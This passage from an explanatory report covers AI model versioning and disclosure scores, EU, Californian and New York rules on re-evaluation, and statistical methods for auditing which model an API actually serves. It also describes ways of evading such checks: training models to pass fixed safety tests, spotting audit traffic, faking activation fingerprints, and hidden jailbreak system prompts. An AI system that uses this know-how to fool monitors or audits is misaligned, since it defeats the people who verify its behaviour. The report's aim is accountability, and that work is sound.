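| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Permits benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
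| Flags safety-relevant changes in its change log | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot by a pinned identifier | 1 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders check the link from an API reply to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

The average score was 16.4 points, or 44 per cent. OpenAI came top with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20, and Meta came last with 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere. Change logs covered launches and prices far better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four providers (the paper gives both figures) documented behaviour changes for each version.

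Anthropic was the only provider to name the snapshot it had evaluated. It gets only partial credit, because some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal snapshots.

GPT-5 shows that extensive documentation can still fail to tie evaluation results to a specific model snapshot. OpenAI published a long system card with safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", and its API offered a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't identify the snapshot behind either set of scores, and OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so an auditor can't establish which rules applied to the tested system. An auditor could reasonably guess that the scores came from the API snapshot, because the date in its name is GPT-5's release date, but couldn't hold OpenAI to that guess if the tested snapshot turned out to be a different one.

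The count for benchmarking is the most debatable. Of the six providers marked as restricting it, only Cohere has a clause that names benchmarking. The other five forbid customers from building competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think those clauses could plausibly be used against benchmarkers. They cite Anthropic's 2025 decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which press reports linked partly to benchmarking. Anthropic told *WIRED* at the time that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the case is weak evidence that such clauses stop safety tests. The clauses could still deter a small research group without lawyers.

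Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria written for them, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the number format of its models. It serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't state. Since Together AI can publish its format, the other hosts presumably could too. Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents.

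The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. Meta's API was only partly open during the study, so Meta may have missed some points because of limited access.

### What has changed since

Most of the study's evidence dates from spring 2026. Providers have since changed their naming, mostly in ways that would not help an auditor.

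OpenAI has stopped putting dates in the names of at least some snapshots. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, gpt-6-astra, whereas the name of GPT-5's snapshot included a date. A snapshot without a date in its name can still have fixed weights, and the page tells customers that snapshots keep behaviour consistent. But if OpenAI replaced the weights behind gpt-6-astra, customers couldn't tell from the name. Customers also can no longer set the temperature or see token probabilities with GPT-6 Astra, which makes outside checks harder.

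In May 2026 OpenAI released an alias called chat-latest for the model that ChatGPT uses. Evaluators can now test roughly what ChatGPT's users get, which partly answers one of the study's complaints. OpenAI updated the snapshot behind the alias in June, August and October, but gave no dated identifiers for these updates in its log. ChatGPT's own models change in the same way. OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, in both ChatGPT and the API, without renaming the model.

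DeepSeek deserves credit for its table of model names and versions, and Anthropic for stating plainly which parts of its service can change. But an outsider can't use any of these four companies' current documentation to check that a reply came from the system described in the safety report.

### Why providers don't announce every change

Some changes are too urgent to evaluate first. If attackers find a phrase on Friday evening that gets past a filter, the provider should block it within the hour, because a week of evaluation would leave everyone exposed. Announcing the fix is also risky, because attackers who read "we now block requests written in Base64" learn what to try on other companies' models. Disclosing the thresholds that trigger a ban for abuse carries a similar risk.

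Providers also have commercial reasons not to disclose these details. A routing rule can reveal which requests a company considers cheap to serve, and a retrieval system may have taken years to build. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist disclosure because it would raise compliance costs, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to adjust the service. A provider that moves customers to a quantised copy to save money has a further reason not to disclose the change.

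The argument from urgency supports delaying disclosure, but not withholding it permanently. Software companies already fix security holes first and publish the details later. AI providers could similarly log an emergency change at once and disclose it a month later. If publishing the details would always be harmful, the provider could give them to a regulator or auditor and tell the public only that a filter changed on a certain date, so customers would know to rerun their tests.

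A confidential log is useful only if the provider can't rewrite it. Publishing a cryptographic commitment to each day's log would prevent that. If an investigator later asked for the log of 12 June, the provider could produce only the version it had written that day. The provider could still have left something out when it wrote the log.

These replies deal well with emergencies and secrets, but less well with the number of changes, since a large service may alter its routing many times a day. The US Food and Drug Administration has faced a milder version of this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that covers certain future changes and the tests each must pass, so the manufacturer needn't apply again for each one.

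### When EU rules require a new evaluation

The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk. The Act itself does not list which changes require a new evaluation.

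A retrained snapshot isn't necessarily a new model in law. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), anything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts is part of that model's life cycle. DeepSeek built V3-0324 on the same base model as V3, so the two would count as one model despite the 20-point jump in competition mathematics. Because one legal "model" can cover many snapshots, the important question is when its documents need updating.

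Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories agree to two levels of checking.

Signatories to the Code run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. Each company chooses and justifies its own points, and the Code suggests defining them by time, training compute, user access or the tools available to the model. Signatories also carry out a full risk assessment before release, and repeat it whenever they have to update the model's report to the EU's AI Office.

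Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in how people use the model, or in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send an update every six months for its most capable models, unless an exception applies, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

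Prompts, filters and number formats aren't among the examples, but changes to them can count because the test is based on effects. Suppose a developer has told the AI Office that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable because a filter blocks requests for working exploits. Removing the filter would undermine that justification, so the developer would have to reassess the risk before doing so. Serving a 4-bit copy of the model would count if the copy were materially more likely to help with attacks. A developer that never tested the copy's refusals might sincerely believe that nothing material had changed.

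The report also covers system prompts. GovAI's brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories commit to specifying how they intend their models to operate. Measure 7.1 of the Code includes the system prompt in that specification. A new prompt therefore makes the report out of date, but it triggers a full assessment only if it materially affects systemic risk.

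These rules cover only systemic risks, which are large-scale ones, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. They would not cover a homework helper that began giving children bad medical advice. The reports go to the AI Office, not to customers. A signatory must attach a version number, date and change log to each update of its safety framework, but the Code does not require the same for updates to the signatory's filters.

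The Code's Transparency chapter, which the European Commission published, commits signatories to keeping model documentation current. The chapter's form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. The suggested evidence is a hash if the developer distributes the model files, or the service's web address if it doesn't. A web address stays the same when the model is updated, so for API models this field gives almost no evidence of which version is running.

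Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely come under these rules. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a model may legally become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantising a model uses a tiny fraction of that, and writing a system prompt uses none. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

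### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

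The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This gives companies a lot of discretion, but they have to follow the definition they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

On a plain reading, a new system prompt or filter doesn't modify the model, so it wouldn't require a new report. Such a change could still break the law indirectly, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. A developer that promised in its framework to run a certain filter would be in breach if it switched that filter off.

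New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's SB 53, and both have the same basic trigger, a new or substantially modified model. A company can therefore plan for the EU, California and New York rules together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this for the EU and California, and includes a part on updating model reports.

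The table shows how the EU and Californian texts would apply to some changes that could affect the homework helper, assuming its model is large enough to be covered.

| Change | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model and keeps its name | New assessment if the risk case materially weakens | New report if the developer's own test for "substantial" is met |
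| The developer removes a filter on which its risk case depends | New assessment before the change | No new report, but possibly a breach of its framework |
| The developer rewrites its system prompt | New assessment only if the effect on systemic risk is material | Probably nothing |
| The developer switches to a 4-bit copy | New assessment only if the effect on systemic risk is material | Unclear |
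| Another company hosts a 4-bit copy | Nothing | Nothing |
| The homework company adds "always help" | Nothing | Nothing |

### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace words such as "material" and "substantial" with three measurable triggers.

A capability trigger would require the provider to repeat the full evaluation when a change moves benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a dangerous capability. A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documentation when replies to a large set of prompts shift measurably in content or format. A component trigger would require the provider to log, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, set of tools, tokenizer or limit on computing per answer, even if behaviour did not change.

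The paper gives no firm thresholds, and they are hard to set because scores vary by chance. A regulator might, for example, require a new evaluation whenever the score on the 1,000 harmful requests changed by at least one percentage point. If the true refusal rate stayed at 97 per cent, chance alone would produce a difference that large in about one comparison in five, so a provider that tested weekly would get about ten false alarms a year. A threshold of three points would almost never give a false alarm.

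But a provider could then lower refusals by two points in each of ten successive updates, from 97 to 77 per cent, without ever reaching the threshold. To prevent this, each version has to be compared with the last fully evaluated one, not with its immediate predecessor. Such a series is realistic, since the model behind deepseek-chat changed ten times in nineteen months.

Component triggers look like the most useful part of the proposal, because they need no threshold and cover changes that existing laws mostly miss. But Abraham and Bucknall class quantisation as a change to the model, so it isn't on the list of components a provider would have to log. A switch to a 4-bit copy would be detected only if it set off a behavioural trigger. Kadadekar's copies still gave good answers when their refusals collapsed, which is a reason to add number format to the list. A log also depends on the provider's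 honesty, and Camargo's proof shows why outsiders couldn't verify it from replies alone.

Providers can also game fixed tests, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. A provider that knows the 1,000 questions can train its model to refuse those and be less strict on all others. They suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set. Even a small private set would reveal this kind of training. If the model refused 97 per cent of the public questions but only 85 per cent of 200 private ones, the gap would be nearly five times the gap chance would typically produce.

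Private test questions don't stay private for long, because the provider receives each one through its API. The Code of Practice offers some protection, since signatories promise not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days in most cases.

This is close to the legal protection for benchmarking that Abraham and Bucknall want alongside their triggers. But it covers only independent evaluators whom the signatory selects under its own published criteria, not a researcher who tests the model through purchased API access.

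## Checking from outputs which model is being served

A change log contains only what the provider chose to write in it. Replies are better evidence because some model had to produce them, and a customer can compare them with replies from a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve. This comparison matters because the stronger protections depend on the provider. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of hosted models and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider.

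Zhou and colleagues also define what a customer would want to check. For every prompt x in the customer's work,

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

where M* is the model in the contract, S is whatever actually answers, D is the distance between their distributions of replies, and ε is the largest difference the customer will accept. In practice, auditors estimate this distance from a sample of replies.

Some tests need only text, while others need token probabilities, a shared random seed or a record of the model's internal activations. More access makes a test more sensitive, but the provider has to grant that access. Most of the tests also need a reference copy of the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models. Suppose the homework company rents an open-weight model from a host.

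### Quick checks on the text

The company cannot reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. When Cai and colleagues tried this, models named only their family or developer, such as Gemma or Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or precision, the models were right less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden system prompt telling the model that it was Llama usually changed its answer.

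Other quick checks are also unreliable for detecting quantised copies. In earlier research, a classifier trained on writing style told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to separate models from their own 8-bit copies, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores were too close to help. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8. Comparing replies word for word at temperature 0 was too strict, because rounding differs even between servers running the correct model. None of the APIs they tried exactly matched a local copy on any of 100 prompts.

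### Model equality testing

Gao and colleagues compare distributions of replies with a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data came from the same source. The auditor sends each prompt several times to both the API and a reference copy, using the same sampling settings. The auditor then assumes the two distributions are equal and tests for evidence against that.

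The auditor needs a measure of how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are different replies from the reference copy, z and z′ are different replies from the API, and E is an average over pairs. The MMD is the average similarity within the reference replies, plus the average similarity within the API's replies, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If the two distributions are equal, the terms cancel on average.

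Suppose the reference copy answers a harmful request with "I can't help" and "I can't assist", while the API returns "I won't help" and "I won't assist". If each word counts as a token, two replies from the same source match in two places, and replies from different sources match in 1.5 places on average. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

To check whether an MMD of 1 is higher than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the MMD each time. The auditor flags the API if fewer than, say, 5 per cent of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the original. Four replies are far too few for this test, because there are only three ways to split them into pairs, and two of those give an MMD of 1.

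A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured it on 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt. Median power was 77.4 per cent across quantised and watermarked copies of five models. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit copies, but that difference matters little. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

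In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 endpoints, each a single Llama model offered by one of nine providers. The test flagged 11 that differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference copies of Meta's models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which co-author Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses this link and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

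A flag doesn't mean that the served model is worse. On a coding benchmark, the MMD between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Formatting can also cause a flag. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the test flagged one host's copy of Mistral every time because the API dropped the space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the test flagged the copy only 21 per cent of the time.

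### When the provider swaps one reply in ten

A provider doesn't have to replace every reply. Suppose the homework company's host sends a random 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model that costs a quarter as much to run. The host saves 7.5 per cent of its computing costs. If the advertised model refuses 97 per cent of harmful requests and the cheaper one refuses 60 per cent, the service as a whole refuses

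0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 60 = 93.3 per cent

Harmful answers per 1,000 requests rise from 30 to 67, and the service falls below a buyer's threshold of 95 per cent.

The MMD changes little when only some replies are swapped, because it is a squared distance. If a tenth of the replies come from the substitute, the MMD is a hundredth of its value under full substitution, and at 20 per cent it is a twenty-fifth. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with replies from their 8-bit copies. With 20 per cent of the replies swapped, the test flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20 per cent even when every reply came from the 8-bit copy, so the median of 77.4 per cent is a poor guide to any particular case.

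### Ranking each reply

Zhu and colleagues send each prompt to the API only once and have the reference copy answer it 100 times. They score every reply by how far down the reference copy's list of likely tokens its words tend to be, averaging the logarithms of the tokens' ranks. They then work out where the API's reply falls among the 100:

r = (number of lower scores + U × number of ties) / 100

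where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 reference replies score lower, 4 tie and U is 0.5, then r is 0.39.

When the API runs the same model in the same way, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten values should land in each tenth of the range. If 30 land in the top tenth, the API is choosing unlikely words too often. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the values are by sorting them and adding up their squared distances from even spacing.

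To account for partial swaps, Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's power over every substitution rate from 0 to 100 per cent. For 4-bit copies of three models, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the MMD. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. Both tests did well at detecting hidden system prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90. This is encouraging for safety because checking the hash of the weights would not detect such a prompt.

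### API-TAIL and honest differences between hosts

Hosts choose their own default temperatures, penalties for repetition and system prompts, often without documenting them. An auditor who treats one configuration as the only honest one will accuse some honest hosts. The newest text-only test, from October 2026, tackles this problem. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, send ordinary prompts to the API once each and run the replies through a reference copy, which gives the probability of every token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Each reply gets the score

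z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the reference copy would expect at that point, and σₜ² is the expected variance. If a reply's total surprisal is 61, the expected total is 40 and the standard deviation is 6, then z is 3.5.

The auditor next finds the single temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, which shift all the replies together. A reply from another model tends to stand out at any temperature. Finally, the auditor counts the replies with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. Mei and colleagues set this threshold by running the reference copy in 16 to 19 honest configurations and choosing a value that none of them exceeded more than 5 per cent of the time.

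The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged the worst-affected endpoint in 6.9 per cent of audits. When they left repetition and presence penalties out of the range of honest configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27 per cent of audits with short replies.

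With 10 per cent of replies swapped, the median power was 99 per cent across 16 combinations of model, substitute and reply length. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the MMD and rank tests on the same honest configurations, those tests had no power against the same swaps. Mei and colleagues used their own adaptations of the two tests, but the comparison suggests that the tests' original results depended on knowing the host's settings.

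The previous version of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. For Qwen3.6-27B served by one provider, the test's power was 33 per cent on short replies and 69 per cent on longer ones. For longer replies from the same model on its developer's platform, it never exceeded 7 per cent, even when a quarter of the replies were swapped. This is a serious gap because serving an old snapshot under a new name is a realistic substitution.

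The chance of detecting a swap depends heavily on the substitute model. If the homework company's host swaps 10 per cent of replies, about 20 of 200 will come from the cheaper model. The chance that none do is less than one in a billion, so the auditor almost certainly has some of the substitute's replies but must recognise them. In the tests with short Qwen replies, the threshold was seven, so the auditor needed at least eight atypical replies. The auditor reaches eight about 92 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the substitute's replies are atypical, but only 25 per cent of the time if 30 per cent are.

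Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the power to detect the previous Qwen on short replies from 33 to 62 per cent. Running five separate audits and accusing the host if any one of them raised a flag would catch it about 86 per cent of the time, but would also accuse the worst-affected honest endpoint in this group about 16 per cent of the time.

API-TAIL's honest configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so it does not test for quantisation. Endpoints serving 4-bit models nearly always passed on short replies. A host could therefore probably still pass after switching to one of the quantised copies that Kadadekar found refused far fewer harmful requests.

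### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of each token's probability along with the text. An auditor can compute these log probabilities on a reference copy of the model and compare the two sets, without waiting for a rare token to appear. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method they examined, because even quantisation shifts the probabilities. But the log probabilities also vary between chips and inference engines, so the auditor has to allow for some difference.

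The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. In March 2025, seven of the eleven surveyed services returned them. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock gave none. A provider can withdraw the feature at any time, as OpenAI has done for GPT-6 Astra. It could also compute the probabilities with the advertised model when it suspected an audit.

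### Token-DiFR and the shared seed

Auditors can learn much more from ordinary text if they know the random numbers the provider used to choose each token. Without those numbers, a provider can serve a worse model and still make its outputs match the expected averages. Karvonen and colleagues showed this by lowering the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its replies were as probable, on average, under the reference copy as an honest provider's. A detector that relied on this average then did little better than chance.

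Their alternative, Token-DiFR, relies on Gumbel-max sampling, which many engines use to pick tokens. The engine gives every possible token a score, adds a random number multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, so that each token is picked as often as its probability requires. They are generated from a seed, so anyone with the same seed and generator can reproduce them.

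The check has five steps.

1. The auditor sends a prompt and a seed, and the provider returns a reply.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the whole reply to the reference copy, which scores every possible token at every position. This takes one pass and is often three to five times faster per token than writing the reply.
3. The auditor recreates the random numbers from the seed, adds them to the scores and finds the token that the reference copy would have picked.
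4. The auditor measures how far the provider's token falls short of that token.
5. The auditor averages the shortfall over many tokens and compares it with results from honest hardware.

The shortfall in step 4 is

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

where t̂ is the reference copy's choice, t* is the provider's token, ℓ is a token's score, g is its random number and T is the temperature. If the tokens match, δ is zero. The auditor caps very large values so that a few odd tokens don't dominate the average.

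Suppose the temperature is 1 and the reference copy gives "I" a score of 5.0 and "Sure" a score of 3.0. The seed adds 0.2 to "I" and 1.9 to "Sure", for totals of 5.2 and 4.9, so the provider should have picked "I". If it returned "Sure", the shortfall δ is 0.3. One such token is weak evidence, but in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B only about one token in 1,000 had a shortfall above 0.15. With a 4-bit copy, about one in 100 had a shortfall above 1.

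To find out how much honest replies vary, Karvonen and colleagues ran each model on two kinds of NVIDIA chip, on one chip or split across four, and on two engines. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the second engine differed from the reference about as much as storing the cache at 8 bits did, so they excluded that engine's replies from the honest group. They say the user must decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

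In most honest set-ups, over 98 per cent of tokens exactly matched the reference copy's choices. Other set-ups also matched often, so the test relies on adding up small differences over many tokens. Llama 3.1 8B matched at 76 per cent of positions even when the provider used the wrong seed, because one token is often so likely that the random numbers can't change the outcome. The 4-bit copies matched 92 or 93 per cent of the time.

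For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough for a 4-bit batch to score higher than an honest one 99.9 per cent of the time. When false alarms were limited to at most 1 per cent, the corresponding accuracy measure was 0.977 out of 1. An 8-bit cache took thousands of tokens to detect. The test largely missed a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, even after 10,000 tokens, when the honest group included different chips, but detected it when the auditor's hardware matched the provider's.

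In principle, this sensitivity also helps detect the 10 per cent swap, because the auditor might judge a single long reply on its own instead of pooling it with replies from the declared model. But Karvonen and colleagues drew their batches of tokens at random from many replies, so their figures may understate how hard it is to judge one 300-token reply.

Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept seeds and use a known sampling procedure, and vLLM already does both. Karvonen and colleagues had not tested the method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. A developer of a closed model could run Token-DiFR on its own servers and might catch faults like those that affected Anthropic in 2025. Outsiders could run it only if the developer gave them the weights.

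Auditors don't need a seed if they request temperature 0, at which the provider should always pick the highest-scoring token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts. Groq's results were consistent with its advertised near-16-bit set-up, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised 8-bit one. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference, but an auditor couldn't tell from the score alone whether a host had an old template or a degraded model.

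### Fingerprints of internal activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These vary continuously, so an auditor can use them to detect a different model even when it outputs the same token. The provider has to record the activations and send them to the auditor, who runs the same text through a reference copy of the model and compares the two sets.

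*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider send a small fingerprint of the model's activations, which changes only a little when the activations change a little. Sending all the activations would be impractical, since the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone produces about 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens. An ordinary hash would be small enough, but the slightest rounding difference would change it completely. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations, which rounding affects least, and treats their positions and values as points on a curve. A polynomial with 128 coefficients can pass through all 128 points, so the provider needs to send only the coefficients, at two bytes each, and one further number used in the encoding, for a total of 258 bytes.

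The auditor rebuilds the values from the polynomial and compares them with those from the reference copy. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For 16-bit models, TOPLOC accepts up to 38 mismatched exponents and small average differences in the mantissas. In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or precision, and had no false alarms when the chips or attention software differed.

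Karvonen and colleagues disagree about precision. They report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed:

f = Pa

Here a is the full list of several thousand activations, P is the matrix and f is a fingerprint of perhaps eight or 32 numbers. The auditor computes a fingerprint the same way on the reference copy and measures the distance between the two. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random compression of this kind roughly preserves distances. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, even after Karvonen and colleagues retuned TOPLOC's threshold for each case.

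Matching activations show that someone ran the text through the right model, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest host could have a model that is cheaper to run write "Sure, here is how", then feed that sentence to the advertised model and record the activations. Those activations would match, although the advertised model would probably have refused the request.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a host must still run the advertised model, so it loses the savings that motivated the fraud. This is only partly convincing, because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can generate one. That is why auditing takes little compute, and a cheating host saves compute the same way. The argument also fails for a host that wants to change what users read and doesn't mind the cost. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR,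 which checks how the provider chose the tokens.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a system that combines such checks. Other people's computers generated text during the training of INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model. The developers used TOPLOC to check the computation and checked the sampling and the data separately. They rewarded the computers' operators for valid work and penalized them for invalid work.

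### Closed models and their own past

For a closed model, an outsider's only baseline is the service's own earlier replies. Gao and colleagues point out that their test can also use last month's replies as the reference set. But the test needs hundreds of replies each time, which gets expensive for anyone who monitors many models daily.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cuts the cost to about a thirtieth by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. Suppose two tokens both score 5.00 and a small change to the model raises one of them to 5.02. At temperature 1, that token's share of the replies rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, which is too little to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 88 per cent. If one token had started with a clear lead, the same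 change would have made no visible difference at temperature 0.01.

An auditor can find border inputs without the weights. The auditor sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. On most of the production services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then records how often each token appears and repeats the measurement later. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. In controlled tests, it detected changes about as well as methods that track token probabilities, which only some APIs return. The test couldn't be run in this form on a service that doesn't let customers set the temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra.

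The test can't show what caused a change or which snapshot the developer tested for a safety report. If monitoring began in April, a steady signal until June shows at most that April's model was still running. The developer might have tested a different one in March.

An evaluator could narrow this gap by recording border inputs through the public API on the day of the safety test, using the same model name, and publishing them with the results. Later users could then check whether the service had changed since the evaluation. This check would still be weaker evidence than a hash, since a test of first tokens can miss changes that appear only later in a reply or only on harmful requests.

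### Providers that recognise an audit

All of these methods assume that the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. A deceptive provider that recognises an audit can treat it differently. Known benchmark questions make an audit easy to recognise, as Cai and colleagues note. So does sending one prompt many times or requesting temperature 0, which most users don't do.

One defence is to make audits look like ordinary use. Zhu et al. and Mei et al. both draw prompts from real conversations and send each one only once. Zhu et al. haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

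This defence is harder to use for safety evaluations, because everyday questions reveal little about refusals. The 1,000 harmful requests from the March test would be more informative, but they are also the easiest for a provider to recognise. An auditor could mix a few new harmful requests into ordinary traffic over several months, but the answer would be slower and less certain.

Another defence is to choose what to check after the provider has answered. *INTELLECT-2* describes random checks of batches that operators have already submitted, so an operator who wants to avoid penalties has to do all the work honestly. Token-DiFR could allow the same for a public service, because an auditor can check any stored reply later using only its text and seed. The provider would have to use reproducible seeds for all its customers, and the customers would have to let the auditor see some of their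 conversations.

Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider, and they recommend attested hardware instead. Output tests can still catch many problems, because less determined providers are probably more common and bugs aren't deliberately concealed.

### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses |
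|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (MMD) | Text; reference copy | Other models, many quantised copies, fine-tuning | Small shares of swapped replies; it can mistake formatting for a different model |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text; 100 reference replies per prompt | Other models, many 4-bit copies, hidden jailbreak prompts | Most 8-bit copies; small swaps when the host's settings are unknown |
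| API-TAIL | Text; reference copy | Swaps of 10 per cent to most other models | Some close predecessors; most quantised copies |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the API; reference copy | Other models and versions, some quantisation | Anything, if the provider withholds or fakes the numbers |
| Token-DiFR | Text, seed and sampling procedure; reference copy | 4-bit copies within about 300 tokens, sampling faults | Very small changes when hardware differs |
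| TOPLOC | Activation fingerprints; reference copy | A different model or prompt | Text that another source wrote; some quantisation |
| Activation-DiFR | Activation fingerprints; reference copy | 4-bit copies within a few tokens | Text that another source wrote |
| Border inputs | Text at very low temperature; earlier replies | A change since the first measurement | What changed, and which snapshot the evaluator tested |

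## Proving which model ran: attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

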